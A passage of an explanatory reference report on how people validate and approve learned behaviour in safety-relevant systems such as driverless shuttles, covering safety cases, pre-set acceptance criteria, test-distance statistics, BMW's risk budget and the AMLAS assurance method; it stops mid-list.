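# Human validation and deployment decisions for learned behaviour in safety-relevant systems

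## What is checked before deployment, and who checks it

Human validation is the work people do to find out whether a system's learned behaviour is safe enough to put into use. *Learned behaviour* is whatever a system does because training fitted its parameters to data, rather than because engineers wrote rules for it. Some cars, aircraft, medical devices and robots now depend on it. Many of these are *safety-relevant systems*, meaning that they can injure people or cause serious damage if they behave wrongly. Before such a system goes into service, somebody makes a *deployment decision* to let a specified version operate in specified conditions, to limit it, or to refuse it. They judge a *release candidate*, which is the exact combination of software, learned parameters and hardware that its makers put forward.

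A hypothetical transit company wants to run 100 driverless shuttles on fixed city routes. Each would drive 10,000 km a month, for a fleet total of one million km. The shuttles have learned from recordings when to brake and when to yield to people at the kerb. All figures about the shuttles, here and later, are illustrative.

### No complete specification to check against

Safety engineers traditionally work from written requirements. They state what the whole vehicle must do, derive requirements for each part, build the parts, and then test each level against its requirements. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this sequence, usually called the V-model. A requirement can be very short. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), by German companies and researchers,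 gives a railway example whose violation anyone can recognise: "Never two trains on the same track segment!"

Part of the shuttle's braking can be specified and tested this way. At 18 km/h the shuttle covers 5 metres a second. If it needs half a second to react and then slows at 2.5 m/s², it stops after 0.5 × 5 + 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 7.5 metres. An engineer can write "brake for any person in the lane within 7.5 metres, plus a margin", and a tester can measure the distance. But the shuttle also has to recognise a person, and nobody can write down which patterns of camera pixels show someone pushing a bicycle in the rain, half hidden by a parked van. Yielding is even harder to specify, because the shuttle also has to anticipate which of the people at the kerb will step out.

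The developers collect recordings, have people label them, and train a neural network on the labelled recordings. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the behaviour of such a component as "specified by means of data". The labels specify what the network should do at a finite number of points, and training determines what it does between them. The network may not match the labels at those points, since training only searches for a good fit.

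Their mathematics shows where the gap lies. Call S the set of situations known to be safe, for example those in which the shuttle can still stop in time. Emergency braking, EB, is safe if EB(S) ⊆ S: braking that starts from a situation in S also ends in one. Engineers can then reason backwards from S to what the part that works the brakes needs to be told about the street. Rueß and Burton write this as wp(controller)(S), the "weakest precondition", and the learned perception part has to satisfy

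∀x ∈ S: perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

For every safe situation x, perception must represent the street well enough for the controller to keep the situation safe. In theory, this is a complete specification, but checking it directly would mean going through every street scene in S, and no list of those scenes exists. Researchers have worked out conditions of this kind for neural networks only in special cases.

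The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, ran into the same problem in practice. Designers normally trace each low-level requirement to the one above it and explain why it is there. With a learned component, "those links are broken", according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The lowest-level requirement is the trained network itself, perhaps thousands of numerical weights, and no one can point to the weight that makes a shuttle yield to a wheelchair user.

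SafeTRANS notes that without complete requirements, testers cannot derive test cases systematically or sort inputs into classes that can each be covered by one test. In one of its examples, the data label people only as "pedestrian", without separating adults from children. A driver assistance system may then predict that a child running after a ball will check for traffic before stepping off the kerb. A test drawn from the same labels would not reveal this error, so someone must first think to distinguish children from adults.

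### The assumptions that fail

Rueß and Burton argue more broadly that systems with learned behaviour undermine three assumptions underlying traditional safety engineering: that a responsible human can take over, that the system behaves deterministically and is therefore testable, and that it operates in a well-defined context. Certification regimes also require a correct and complete specification before operation begins.

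Human takeover is the first safeguard to be lost, because emergency braking has to happen faster than a person can react and a driverless shuttle has nobody at the wheel.

The FAA treats a network whose training has ended as a fixed, deterministic algorithm, so Rueß and Burton's argument that these systems are harder to test because they are non-deterministic is too strong as a general statement. But Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, point out that even "frozen" systems can be unpredictable, either because the training data represent some region of possible inputs poorly or because the network has fitted its examples too closely. A barely visible change in the input can then produce an abrupt change in the output. Some networks also carry an internal state, so the same image can lead to different answers at different moments. A tester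 who sees the shuttle stop for a dummy in a grey coat therefore has less evidence than common sense suggests that it will stop for one in a beige coat.

The well-defined context is the hardest to restore. Rueß and Burton cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that resulted from a rare combination of a brightly lit sky and a truck's white colour, height and angle. Contexts also change over time. SafeTRANS observes that a data set representative of city streets in 2000 would have contained no e-scooters, so it would no longer have been representative by 2020.

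Rueß and Burton conclude that, for these reasons, engineers cannot readily apply established standards such as DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. They call their text sketchy and provocative, and it offers more argument than evidence, but later work mostly supports their conclusion. The FAA finds existing software guidance inadequate for learned components, and Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report wide agreement that machine learning disrupts safety engineering methods.

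Rueß and Burton also list ways around the problem. Engineers can restrict what the learned part may do, or collect driving scenarios until few surprises remain. They can add a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the learned part during operation and can override it. Or they can give up on learning and use conventional control. Rueß and Burton think such measures rescue only a small class of systems. A slow shuttle on a fixed route is closer to that class than a car that must drive anywhere, so their pessimism applies less to the shuttle, though it still has to share the street with children.

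### What an approver judges instead

If there is no complete specification, the person who approves a system has to judge something else, and three terms describe it.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as places, weather, speeds and users. It can be very narrow. According to SafeTRANS, the construction of the track and stations on line 1 of the Paris metro keeps people and other trains out of the way, which greatly simplifies the domain but costs a lot to guarantee. The shuttle's domain might be six named routes, by day, below 20 km/h and without snow, but it still includes pedestrians and cyclists because nobody can fence them out.

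*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures have been applied. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies stress that no system has zero risk, and that "safe" means the risk is below what society tolerates in that context. Setting a numerical limit is a separate task that should be finished before testing starts.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rueß and Burton contrast this with older practice, in which a manufacturer showed that it had followed prescribed steps rather than that the product itself was safe. They also describe a proposal that breaks the argument into three claims: the system does what it is supposed to do, its makers have properly specified what it is supposed to do, and it causes no unacceptable harm. For learned behaviour, much of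 the difficulty lies in the second claim, which depends heavily on human judgement.

Vehicle regulators have now built this approach into law. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the text, which requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test virtually, on a track and on real roads, document a safety case, and keep monitoring its vehicles after release. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. This gives a lot of responsibility to whoever reviews the safety case, because a weak argument is harder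 to spot than a failed braking test.

### Approving a version, supervising a vehicle

"Human in the loop" can refer to the person who approves a release candidate or the person who supervises the shuttles in operation. This section is about the approver, who works from documents and test results over days or weeks and decides about a version that will run in every vehicle. The supervisor watches a situation unfold and may have only seconds to act.

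A developer may argue that a weakness in the learned braking is tolerable because a remote operator can step in. The approver should ask for evidence of this, as with any other claim in the safety case, and has reason to be suspicious. SafeTRANS describes a dispute over cars that hand control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention. Rebuilding the driver's awareness seemed to take so long that one might as well automate the car fully, and some companies thought a safe handover was impossible with current techniques.

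### Four ways a system can change

An approval covers one version of a system, so it matters how long that version lasts. SafeTRANS distinguishes learning once in advance from three ways of adapting later. The shuttle examples below are illustrative.

| Way of changing | SafeTRANS's term | In the shuttle fleet | What an approver can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Single-shot learning | The parameters stay as released | The version that will run |
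| Batch updated | Cyclic learning | Shuttles send recordings back; engineers retrain and release a new version | Each new version, before release |
| Learning passively in the field | Passive self-learning | Each shuttle adjusts its own parameters from the traffic it happens to meet | The starting version and the learning procedure |
| Experimenting actively in the field | Active self-learning | A shuttle varies how long it waits at a crossing, to see how pedestrians respond | The starting version, the learning procedure and the limits on experiments |

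Validation becomes much harder when a system moves from batch updates to learning in the field. The FAA makes the same distinction, between "learned" and "learning" systems. Each new version of a learned system goes through safety assurance, but for a system that keeps learning in operation "it is not possible to qualify each version". Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that two systems of the same type would diverge if they met different environments. A hundred shuttles learning separately would soon become a hundred different systems, and none would match the one that was approved. Active experiments add another hazard, because the shuttle then does things to pedestrians in order to learn from them.

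The terms here are easy to confuse. Fernández Llorca and colleagues use "self-learning" for finding patterns without human supervision, wherever that happens, and "continuous learning" for training during operation. In this report, *learning in operation* means any change to learned parameters in the deployed system itself, without a new release.

An earlier SafeTRANS working group sorted systems differently. In 2016 Heidl and Damm, in *Recommendations on Actions and Research Challenges*, set out four evolution stages:

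1. Functional automated systems handle limited tasks, such as parking, in an exactly specified context.
2. Mission-oriented systems string together a sequence of manageable situations, as a highway pilot does.
3. Collaborative systems negotiate goals and plans with other machines and with people.
4. Autopoietic systems, a term borrowed from biology for things that keep remaking themselves, extend their own perception and actions and learn without supervision during operation.

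These stages describe how independently a system acts, and only the last includes learning in operation. The shuttle would be at about the second stage whether its makers update it yearly or weekly, so an approver can infer little from the stage alone about how often a new check will be due.

Heidl and Damm held that unsupervised learning on board was "not possible now and in the near future". That is probably no longer true of what hardware can do, but it remained true for years of what anyone could responsibly approve. SafeTRANS's later roadmap treats field learning as attractive but says that guarantees for it are even less understood than for learning done once in advance. The FAA calls it a research topic, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues report a preliminary consensus among vehicle regulators against permitting it.

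### Who knows what

Titles vary between industries, but six roles recur, and none of them comes with a full view.

The *developer* trains the system and knows the most about its data, its design and the attempts that failed. But developers often cannot explain why the network decides as it does. They also do not always know how well their data cover the intended streets because, as the National Academies observe, many projects reuse data collected for another purpose. The developer is rarely a single party. Fernández Llorca and colleagues count data collectors, annotators, makers of training software and suppliers of built-in components among those involved, so some of the knowledge is held by firms that never meet the approver.

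The *test owner* decides what to test, keeps the test data separate from the training data, and knows which tests the team dropped for lack of time. An *independent assessor*, who has no stake in the release date, examines the safety case but sees only what the developer discloses and the results of any spot checks the contract allows.

The *approving body* makes the deployment decision. It may be a public authority or, where the law lets manufacturers certify their own products, a committee inside the company. It usually learns about the system from summaries. The *regulator* writes the rules and is the only party that can compare manufacturers. Heidl and Damm wanted to improve this comparison through a publicly accredited trust centre, to which companies would send anonymised field data. The regulator's weakness is its limited expertise in AI. The FAA admits that it cannot rely on its conventional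 aviation experience for AI, and has hired a chief scientific adviser and several certification specialists with a background in the field.

The last party is the *adopting organisation*, which in the example is the transit company. It knows that a school empties onto route 4 at half past three and that the market blocks the pavement on Saturdays, but it knows the least about the network. Nobody will test the school crossing unless someone passes this local knowledge on to the test owner.

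The FAA insists that responsibility rests with the designer and developer, never with the AI. This is partly why it avoids describing AI in human terms.

### Conditions for a conscious deployment decision

A *conscious deployment decision* is one made by a named person or body who knows the evidence and its gaps, is able to refuse, and records the reasons. A signature on a release form does not by itself show that anyone made such a decision. The seven conditions below are this reference's own working definition, drawn from the problems described above and not from any standard.

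1. **An identified version.** Safety regulation certifies a specific version, and small differences count. SafeTRANS warns that compressing a network to fit a vehicle's computer changes what the network does. Results from the uncompressed network in the laboratory therefore do not settle the matter for the shuttle.

2. **A stated use.** The safety case holds only inside the operational design domain. "City traffic" is too vague to approve; six routes by day without snow is something people can test and enforce.

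3. **Criteria set beforehand.** An *acceptance criterion* is a condition, fixed before testing, that the evidence must meet. Written requirements used to do much of this work. Where they are missing, a team that sees its results first can nearly always find a standard that the results satisfy.

4. **Evidence with known gaps.** Rueß and Burton divide situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. No amount of testing empties the last group. An approver can still insist on a list of what nobody has tested, such as children at dusk or a new type of scooter.

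5. **Time and competence to judge.** The National Academies found minimal contact between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. One approver will seldom command both fields, so the approving body needs people from each, and enough days to read what they receive.

6. **Real power to refuse.** Under the new UN rules the manufacturer has to demonstrate that its system poses no unreasonable risk, as Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports. That burden means little if the launch date is already public and the approver works for the person who announced it.

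7. **A way to withdraw the system.** A safety case becomes invalid, SafeTRANS notes, when the environment changes in ways that matter for safety. Someone must be watching for that, and must be able to take all 100 shuttles off the road, or return them to an earlier version, without first having to win an argument about whether to do so.

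## Setting the risk limits before testing

To set an acceptance criterion, a decision-maker has to turn "safe enough" into a statement that test results can contradict. For the shuttles, the criterion might require 95% confidence that the release candidate causes fewer than one injury crash per million km on its six routes. Engineers can work out how to test this, but the limit itself expresses how much risk passengers and pedestrians should have to bear, so it cannot be derived from anything about the shuttle.

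### Three standards for "safe enough"

Vehicle engineers usually aim for *absence of unreasonable risk*, which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) recommends as the top claim of a safety case. The phrase sets no numerical limit on its own. A panel could approve a shuttle with no proven crash rate if the argument were good enough, or refuse one with an excellent average because its makers left a hazard at a school crossing that they could have removed cheaply. The robotaxi company Waymo, for instance, weighs twelve criteria rather than one rate. Because this approach relies on judgement, two panels can read the same file and disagree.

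A *human benchmark* requires the system to do at least as well as human drivers. The stricter form, which engineers call a positive risk balance, requires the system to reduce harm on average. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a related principle, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, that compares a new system with the existing one. Under GAMAB, the second generation of shuttles would have to match the first generation rather than a bus driver.

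An *absolute rate target* is a fixed limit on how often failures or harm may occur, set without reference to how well people drive. Engineers of industrial and electronic safety systems commonly use such targets. The strictest grade in their general standard, IEC 61508, allows between one and ten dangerous failures per billion hours. Another way to set a target is to take the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year, and allow a new technology to add at most a twentieth of that. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes BMW's approach, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) convert this limit to 2.5 deaths per 100 million hours for someone who spends 400 hours a year in the vehicle.

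An absolute risk limit and a human benchmark can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose human drivers cause one injury crash per 400,000 km in a crowded old town and one per 2 million km in a quiet suburb, and the absolute limit is one per million km. In the old town, a shuttle with one injury crash per 700,000 km would fail the absolute limit but meet the human benchmark, because it would be safer than the drivers it replaced. In the suburb, a shuttle with one per 1.5 million km would meet the absolute limit but fail the human benchmark, because it would cause more injury crashes than human drivers do.

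Lawmakers tend to mix the standards. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, found that UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that can drive themselves while a driver stands by, and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles both demand absence of unreasonable risk. Both define "unreasonable" as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose, which makes the standard a human benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 directly uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. The global rules adopted in June 2026 similarly require driving that matches or exceeds that of a competent human, according to UN News (2026).

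Germany's implementing regulation is poorly drafted because it sets inconsistent risk limits. One clause says that operation must not endanger life and limb, and another requires the authorities to revoke a permit if such hazards "cannot be ruled out". Nolte and colleagues point out that, taken literally, this bans every automated vehicle. Elsewhere the regulation allows the risk that is typical of local traffic, but an annex calls for test cases that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A shuttle exactly as safe as the local drivers would therefore meet the local-traffic standard but not the one in the annex.

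"Competent and careful" driving is also hard to measure, because crash statistics cover all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and nobody records the careful drivers' kilometres separately. A manufacturer that merely matches the statistics has therefore met an easier standard than the wording suggests. It can add a safety factor, but then someone has to justify the factor's size.

A system's average could also improve while it injured more children, as long as it bumped fewer cars. Loba and colleagues therefore separate global criteria, which apply to the system's total record, from scenario-based criteria, which apply to particular situations. The transit company would be wise to set both a limit for all injury crashes together and a separate one for failures to yield at the school crossing.

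### The rule of three

Suppose crashes happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per km. The probability of driving n km without a crash is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

After n km with no crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one crash with a probability above 95%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The general version is in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives it as a required distance of −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too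 dangerous. The other rows below follow from the paper's formula for tests that allow some crashes. The fleet figures are illustrative.

| Claim to demonstrate at 95% confidence | Events allowed | Distance needed | Time for 100 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one injury crash per million km | 0 | 3 million km | 3 months |
| Fewer than one injury crash per million km | 1 | 4.7 million km | almost 5 months |
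| Fewer than one injury crash per million km | 2 | 6.3 million km | just over 6 months |
| Fewer than one death per 100 million km | 0 | 300 million km | 25 years |
| Fewer than one death per 100 million km | 1 | 474 million km | almost 40 years |

The times assume that all 100 shuttles are already driving their full mileage. A test fleet of ten would need two and a half years for the injury claim and 250 years for the claim about deaths. The test conditions also have to resemble those of the service. Three million km on an empty ring road would satisfy the formula but give the approver no evidence about how safely the shuttles drive through the market.

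To have a good chance of completing the test without an injury crash, the shuttle must be far safer than the limit requires. If its true rate were one injury crash per 3 million km, a third of the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of completing 3 million km without one. For a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about one per 28 million km. This gives the developers a strong motive to relax the rules once the test is under way.

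### Why the limits must come first

If the shuttles injure a cyclist after 2.9 million km, the team might propose extending the test to 4.7 million km, because a test of that length allows one event. After a second injury, it could extend the test again to 6.3 million km. Each test is sound if the team chooses it beforehand. Using them one after another gives a shuttle that only just fails the standard more than one chance to pass by luck. Its probability of approval rises from 5% to 7.6% with one extension and to about 9% with two.

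Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, and Betschinske and colleagues hold that such a test does not permit an extension. The team has to record a failure, change the system if the event was serious, and start again from zero. Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks at the data and do allow an extension, but they rarely shorten the route to approval. When α is 1%, they need less distance than the simple test only if the designers accept that a system which meets the stricter design target will fail the test more than 92% of the time.

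A team could also make the test easier by lowering the confidence level. ISO 21448 does not prescribe one, and according to Betschinske and colleagues its own example uses 67%. At that level the shuttles would need to drive little more than one million km instead of three million. After the cyclist's injury, the team could also decide that bruises do not count, or that the shuttle was not to blame. Some of these arguments may be right, but they cannot be trusted if the team makes them after seeing the results. The written criterion should therefore fix what counts as an event, the confidence level, the routes, the distance, and what happens after a failure.

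### The limits of proof by testing

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined software on which lives depend, such as flight controls. A common target for such software is one catastrophic failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which is too long to test in practice. They argued that running several separately written programs side by side does not solve this problem, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently without about as much testing.

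The reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by asking what an observer should believe. Someone who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and then sees the shuttles drive 3 million km without a failure, should give only even odds that the next 3 million km will also be free of failures. Failure-free testing therefore supports predictions over only about the same distance as the test.

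Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American traffic then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. By RAND's method, showing that the rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers would take almost 5 billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates that a fleet with this lower rate would kill about 43 people over that distance.

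Counting deaths cannot establish that a system is safe before release, so an approver who asks for a proven death rate will either refuse every system or accept a number calculated by some other method. The lack of a proven rate does not show that a system is unsafe.

### Shorter routes and what they assume

One reply is to *decompose* the risk. A death requires a chain of events, and the earlier events are common enough to count. Suppose the shuttle sometimes loses track of a person near the lane and, for illustration, that the person is stepping into its path in 1 of 10 such cases, cannot get clear in 1 of 5 of those, and dies in 1 of 20 of the resulting collisions. One lost track in 1,000 then ends in a death, so a limit of one death per 100 million km becomes a limit of one lost track per 100,000 km. The fleet can test that limit in 300,000 km, which takes nine days.

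The saving depends on the fractions. If the shuttle mostly loses track of people *because* they step out suddenly, the first fraction is close to 1 instead of 1/10, and the required distance grows tenfold. The same limit also has to cover the shuttle's other dangerous behaviours. Betschinske and colleagues add that the fractions may depend on the system, because a vehicle that drives differently gets into different situations. Values from an older model may therefore not apply. The uncertainties also add up, so if engineers establish two links with 97.5% confidence each, they can claim only 95% confidence in both together.

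Another method uses *surrogate events*, incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as near misses, and measures how close each came to a collision. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare large values, extrapolates from these measurements to predict how often collisions will happen. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and co-workers used this method to predict collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics, with much less driving than a zero-event test needs. The predictions depended heavily on how closeness was measured. The method also assumes that collisions are simply the worst near misses. That seems plausible for a shuttle that brakes a little late, but it fails for one that never detects a person, because that shuttle may not have a series of near misses before it hits someone.

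Using *prior evidence* is the most promising response, but also the easiest to abuse. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. If the starting belief is confident enough, almost any test can be short. *Conservative Bayesian inference* limits this abuse by having the assessor commit to only a few modest statements about the failure rate, then using the least favourable belief consistent with them in the calculation.

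For the shuttles, suppose that design reviews and simulation justify 80% confidence that the rate is below one injury crash per 10 million km. The least favourable reading puts that 80% exactly at one per 10 million, and the other 20% just above the limit of one per million. After n million clean km, the confidence that the shuttle meets the limit is

0.8e^(−0.1n) / (0.8e^(−0.1n) + 0.2e^(−n)),

which reaches 95% at 1.7 million km instead of 3 million. That is a real saving. Applied to deaths, though, the same reasoning cuts 300 million km only to about 170 million, or 14 years. To bring the test within reach, the assessor would have to start at almost 95%, and then nearly all the proof lies in whatever justified the starting belief.

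Conservatism can also lengthen a test. In RAND's example with 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* found that the conservative method needed 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods. Its advantage comes from records with no failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, defend the approach for vehicles whose design gives strong grounds for expecting safety. Betschinske and colleagues see no accepted way to turn expert opinion into a starting belief, so they advise assessors to start from ignorance until there is one. Starting from ignorance requires exactly the same test distance as the rule of three. The two groups therefore disagree less about statistics than about whether design evidence justifies a number, which an approver can settle only by examining that evidence.

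Other methods change the driving or replace some of it. Testers can choose difficult routes and correct for the difficulty afterwards, or replay recorded drives through new software. They can also estimate the total risk by adding up separate scenarios, multiplying how often each one occurs by the chance of a crash and its consequences. Nobody seems to have published a working correction for difficult routes. Replay depends on the recordings still fitting the vehicle, and the scenario method depends on having a complete list of scenarios. Betschinske and colleagues rated ten such approaches, including these three. They called their ratings subjective and concluded that every approach had a missing piece or another substantial flaw, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

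### How BMW divided its target

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which is on sale, combines several of these replies. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At *Level 3*, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Werling and colleagues warn that their examples sacrifice realism, "particularly regarding numerical values", so the figures below illustrate the method, not the car's actual safety.

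The top-level target is a positive risk balance, which means that for each level of injury, the car's rate times a safety factor must stay below the human rate. The example assumes 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, which gives a human rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe or fatal injuries. The car's rate leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the car cannot prevent. For a fair comparison, the human rate must leave out the equivalent collisions.

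The engineers then list hazard scenarios and give each a share of the total. For a short-lived hazard they calculate

injury rate = how often the scenario occurs × probability that the car reacts wrongly × probability of a collision × probability of injury.

Their next step depends on the result. They accept the risk of a tree falling in front of the car because it would cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the car never reacted. For automatic lane changes, they suppose that the required failure rate is unrealistically low for the sensors, so they drop the function. In their example, the car also meets a vehicle stopped half across the lane every 50 hours, which would cause two deaths per 1,000 hours if the car never reacted. To stay within a limit of one death per billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most 1 of 2 million of these encounters.

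Nobody can stage 2 million encounters on a test track, so BMW addresses the problem with redundancy. Camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) each watch the road, and the car brakes when any two detect an obstacle. In the worked example, the three channels miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 obstacles. The engineers add one to each count of failures and two to the number of trials, so that a channel with no misses isn't assigned a failure probability of zero. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Supporting that figure by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 stops without a failure, a hundred times as many as the 1,000 trials used here. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed, but the estimated risk is still some 20 times too high for the half-blocked lane, so testing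 can't be eliminated.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation, as Butler and Finelli would have predicted. Stationary objects are hard to separate from their background with either radar or lidar. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Werling and colleagues therefore model such shared causes explicitly and simulate the scenario many times. In their example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe injuries per hour, roughly seven times the budget for the whole car. Speed was the main source of risk in the simulation, so the engineers capped how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, which brought the example within its limit.

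The risk budget covers weaknesses in performance, such as a missed detection, but not ordinary programming errors. Engineers have no accepted way to estimate the probability of those errors, so BMW relies on prescribed development practices. Engineers repeatedly refine the design, replace cautious assumptions with data and shift shares of the budget between scenarios until the total meets the target. Much of this is sensible engineering, but revising assumptions until the result is acceptable is close to optional stopping. Werling and colleagues guard against part of this problem by keeping the validation data away from the developers. An assessor could also require a log of every change to an assumption, including its direction and the reason for it. Loba and colleagues list how to divide a risk budget well as a topic for future research.

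BMW reports that the cars on the road are performing within expectations. The framework paper gives no field figures that would let an outsider check this.

### What a new version inherits

All these calculations apply to one system with one failure rate. Kilometres driven before retraining are evidence only about the old version, and the retrained version may fail more often.

Frequent updates make this problem severe. If the transit company installs a new version every month, each version drives at most a million km before it is replaced. The rule of three then never gives a bound below three injury crashes per million km, even after the fleet has driven 100 million km without hurting anyone. The company could never show that it meets its limit of one injury crash per million km by counting crashes alone.

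Discarding those 100 million km would be wasteful, but reusing them requires a reason to think the new version is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much evidence can be reused when a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of the winter driving and 9% of the summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under conservative Bayesian inference, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count as about 120 summer ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less, because the remaining 10% doubt limits how much it can count.

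Their vehicle stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. The ratio does not transfer to a retrained shuttle, for which "no worse" is also harder to defend. Weather records can show that summer has less rain, but no such record shows that a network that has become better at detecting cyclists has not become worse at detecting wheelchairs. To account for changing software, Zhao and colleagues fitted trends to 51 months of *disengagements* (moments when a human driver takes over) in Waymo's road tests. Such a trend describes how a series of versions has improved, but the next version may not follow it.

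A decomposed argument makes it easier to identify which evidence still applies to a new version of the network. How often people step off the kerb on route 4, and how badly a collision at 18 km/h injures them, do not depend on the network's parameters. Those estimates still apply unless the new version changes how people behave around the shuttle, for example by making them wait longer at crossings. The probability that the network misses a person has to be estimated again, but engineers can do this without repeating every test. BMW records the sensor data from its track experiments and runs each new software version on the recordings. This works as long as the sensors and their positions stay the same. A recording also cannot show how a pedestrian would have responded to a shuttle that braked earlier.

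The transit company should therefore write its rules for reusing evidence into the acceptance criteria before training the next version. The rules might allow the kerb counts to be reused for a year, require the new network to be tested on every recorded near miss, and exclude old crash-free kilometres if a sensor has moved. If the company waits until after it has tested the new version, it will already know how much old evidence it needs when it decides which evidence counts.

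## Producing evidence a decision can rest on

Once the transit company has set its limits, engineers must show that a particular release candidate meets them. Much of this work happens before anyone drives a test route. A result is weak evidence if nobody knows which version produced it or if the network was trained on the test images.

Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for organising the work, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, introduced it, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply it to a car's stop-sign detector. It has six stages:

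1. **Scoping.** Engineers describe the learned component, the vehicle around it and the environment. From the vehicle's hazard analysis they take the safety requirements that this component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for the model, then check the translation by expert review or simulation.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
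4. **Learning.** Developers train candidate models, log their design choices and select one using the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test that model on data it has never met. Where they can, they add mathematical proofs.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model on the vehicle's computer, check their earlier assumptions about hardware and sensors, test again and plan the monitoring.

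Each stage adds a part to the safety case, and a failure can send engineers back to an earlier stage. If the detector fails in fog during stage 5, they may have to revise a requirement from stage 2 and collect more foggy images.

### Identifying the version and its history

To freeze a release candidate, engineers stop changing it and record everything that can affect its behaviour. For the shuttle, that includes the learned parameters, the code that prepares camera images, the software libraries, the computer, and the sensors with their calibration. Engineers can compute each file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

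Fingerprints do not cover the hardware. If a workshop replaces a cracked camera and mounts the new one pointing two degrees too far down, every file still matches its fingerprint, but the camera's aim is 0.7 metres too low at a distance of 20 metres. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists calibration among the changes that can alter risk.

The evidence should also include a record of how the model was made, because training involves chance and a team that repeats the same procedure gets a different network. AMLAS therefore requires one log of how the team produced the data and another of how it developed the model. If the shuttle fails to detect a wheelchair user, an assessor should be able to find out which training images contained wheelchairs, who labelled them and which training run used them.

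Teams often discover that their records are poor only when they cannot reproduce a failure. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed testing experts at nine companies that work on automated driving. One expert described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Without exact version records, a team investigating such a failure cannot tell whether the conditions were identical.

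### Requirements that a test can fail

For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, which might come from a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Knowing how many signs the car will pass, engineers can calculate the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so they then work out how many frames the detector has to get right. The example ends with three requirements:

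- The detector finds a stop sign, in its correct location, in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of it.
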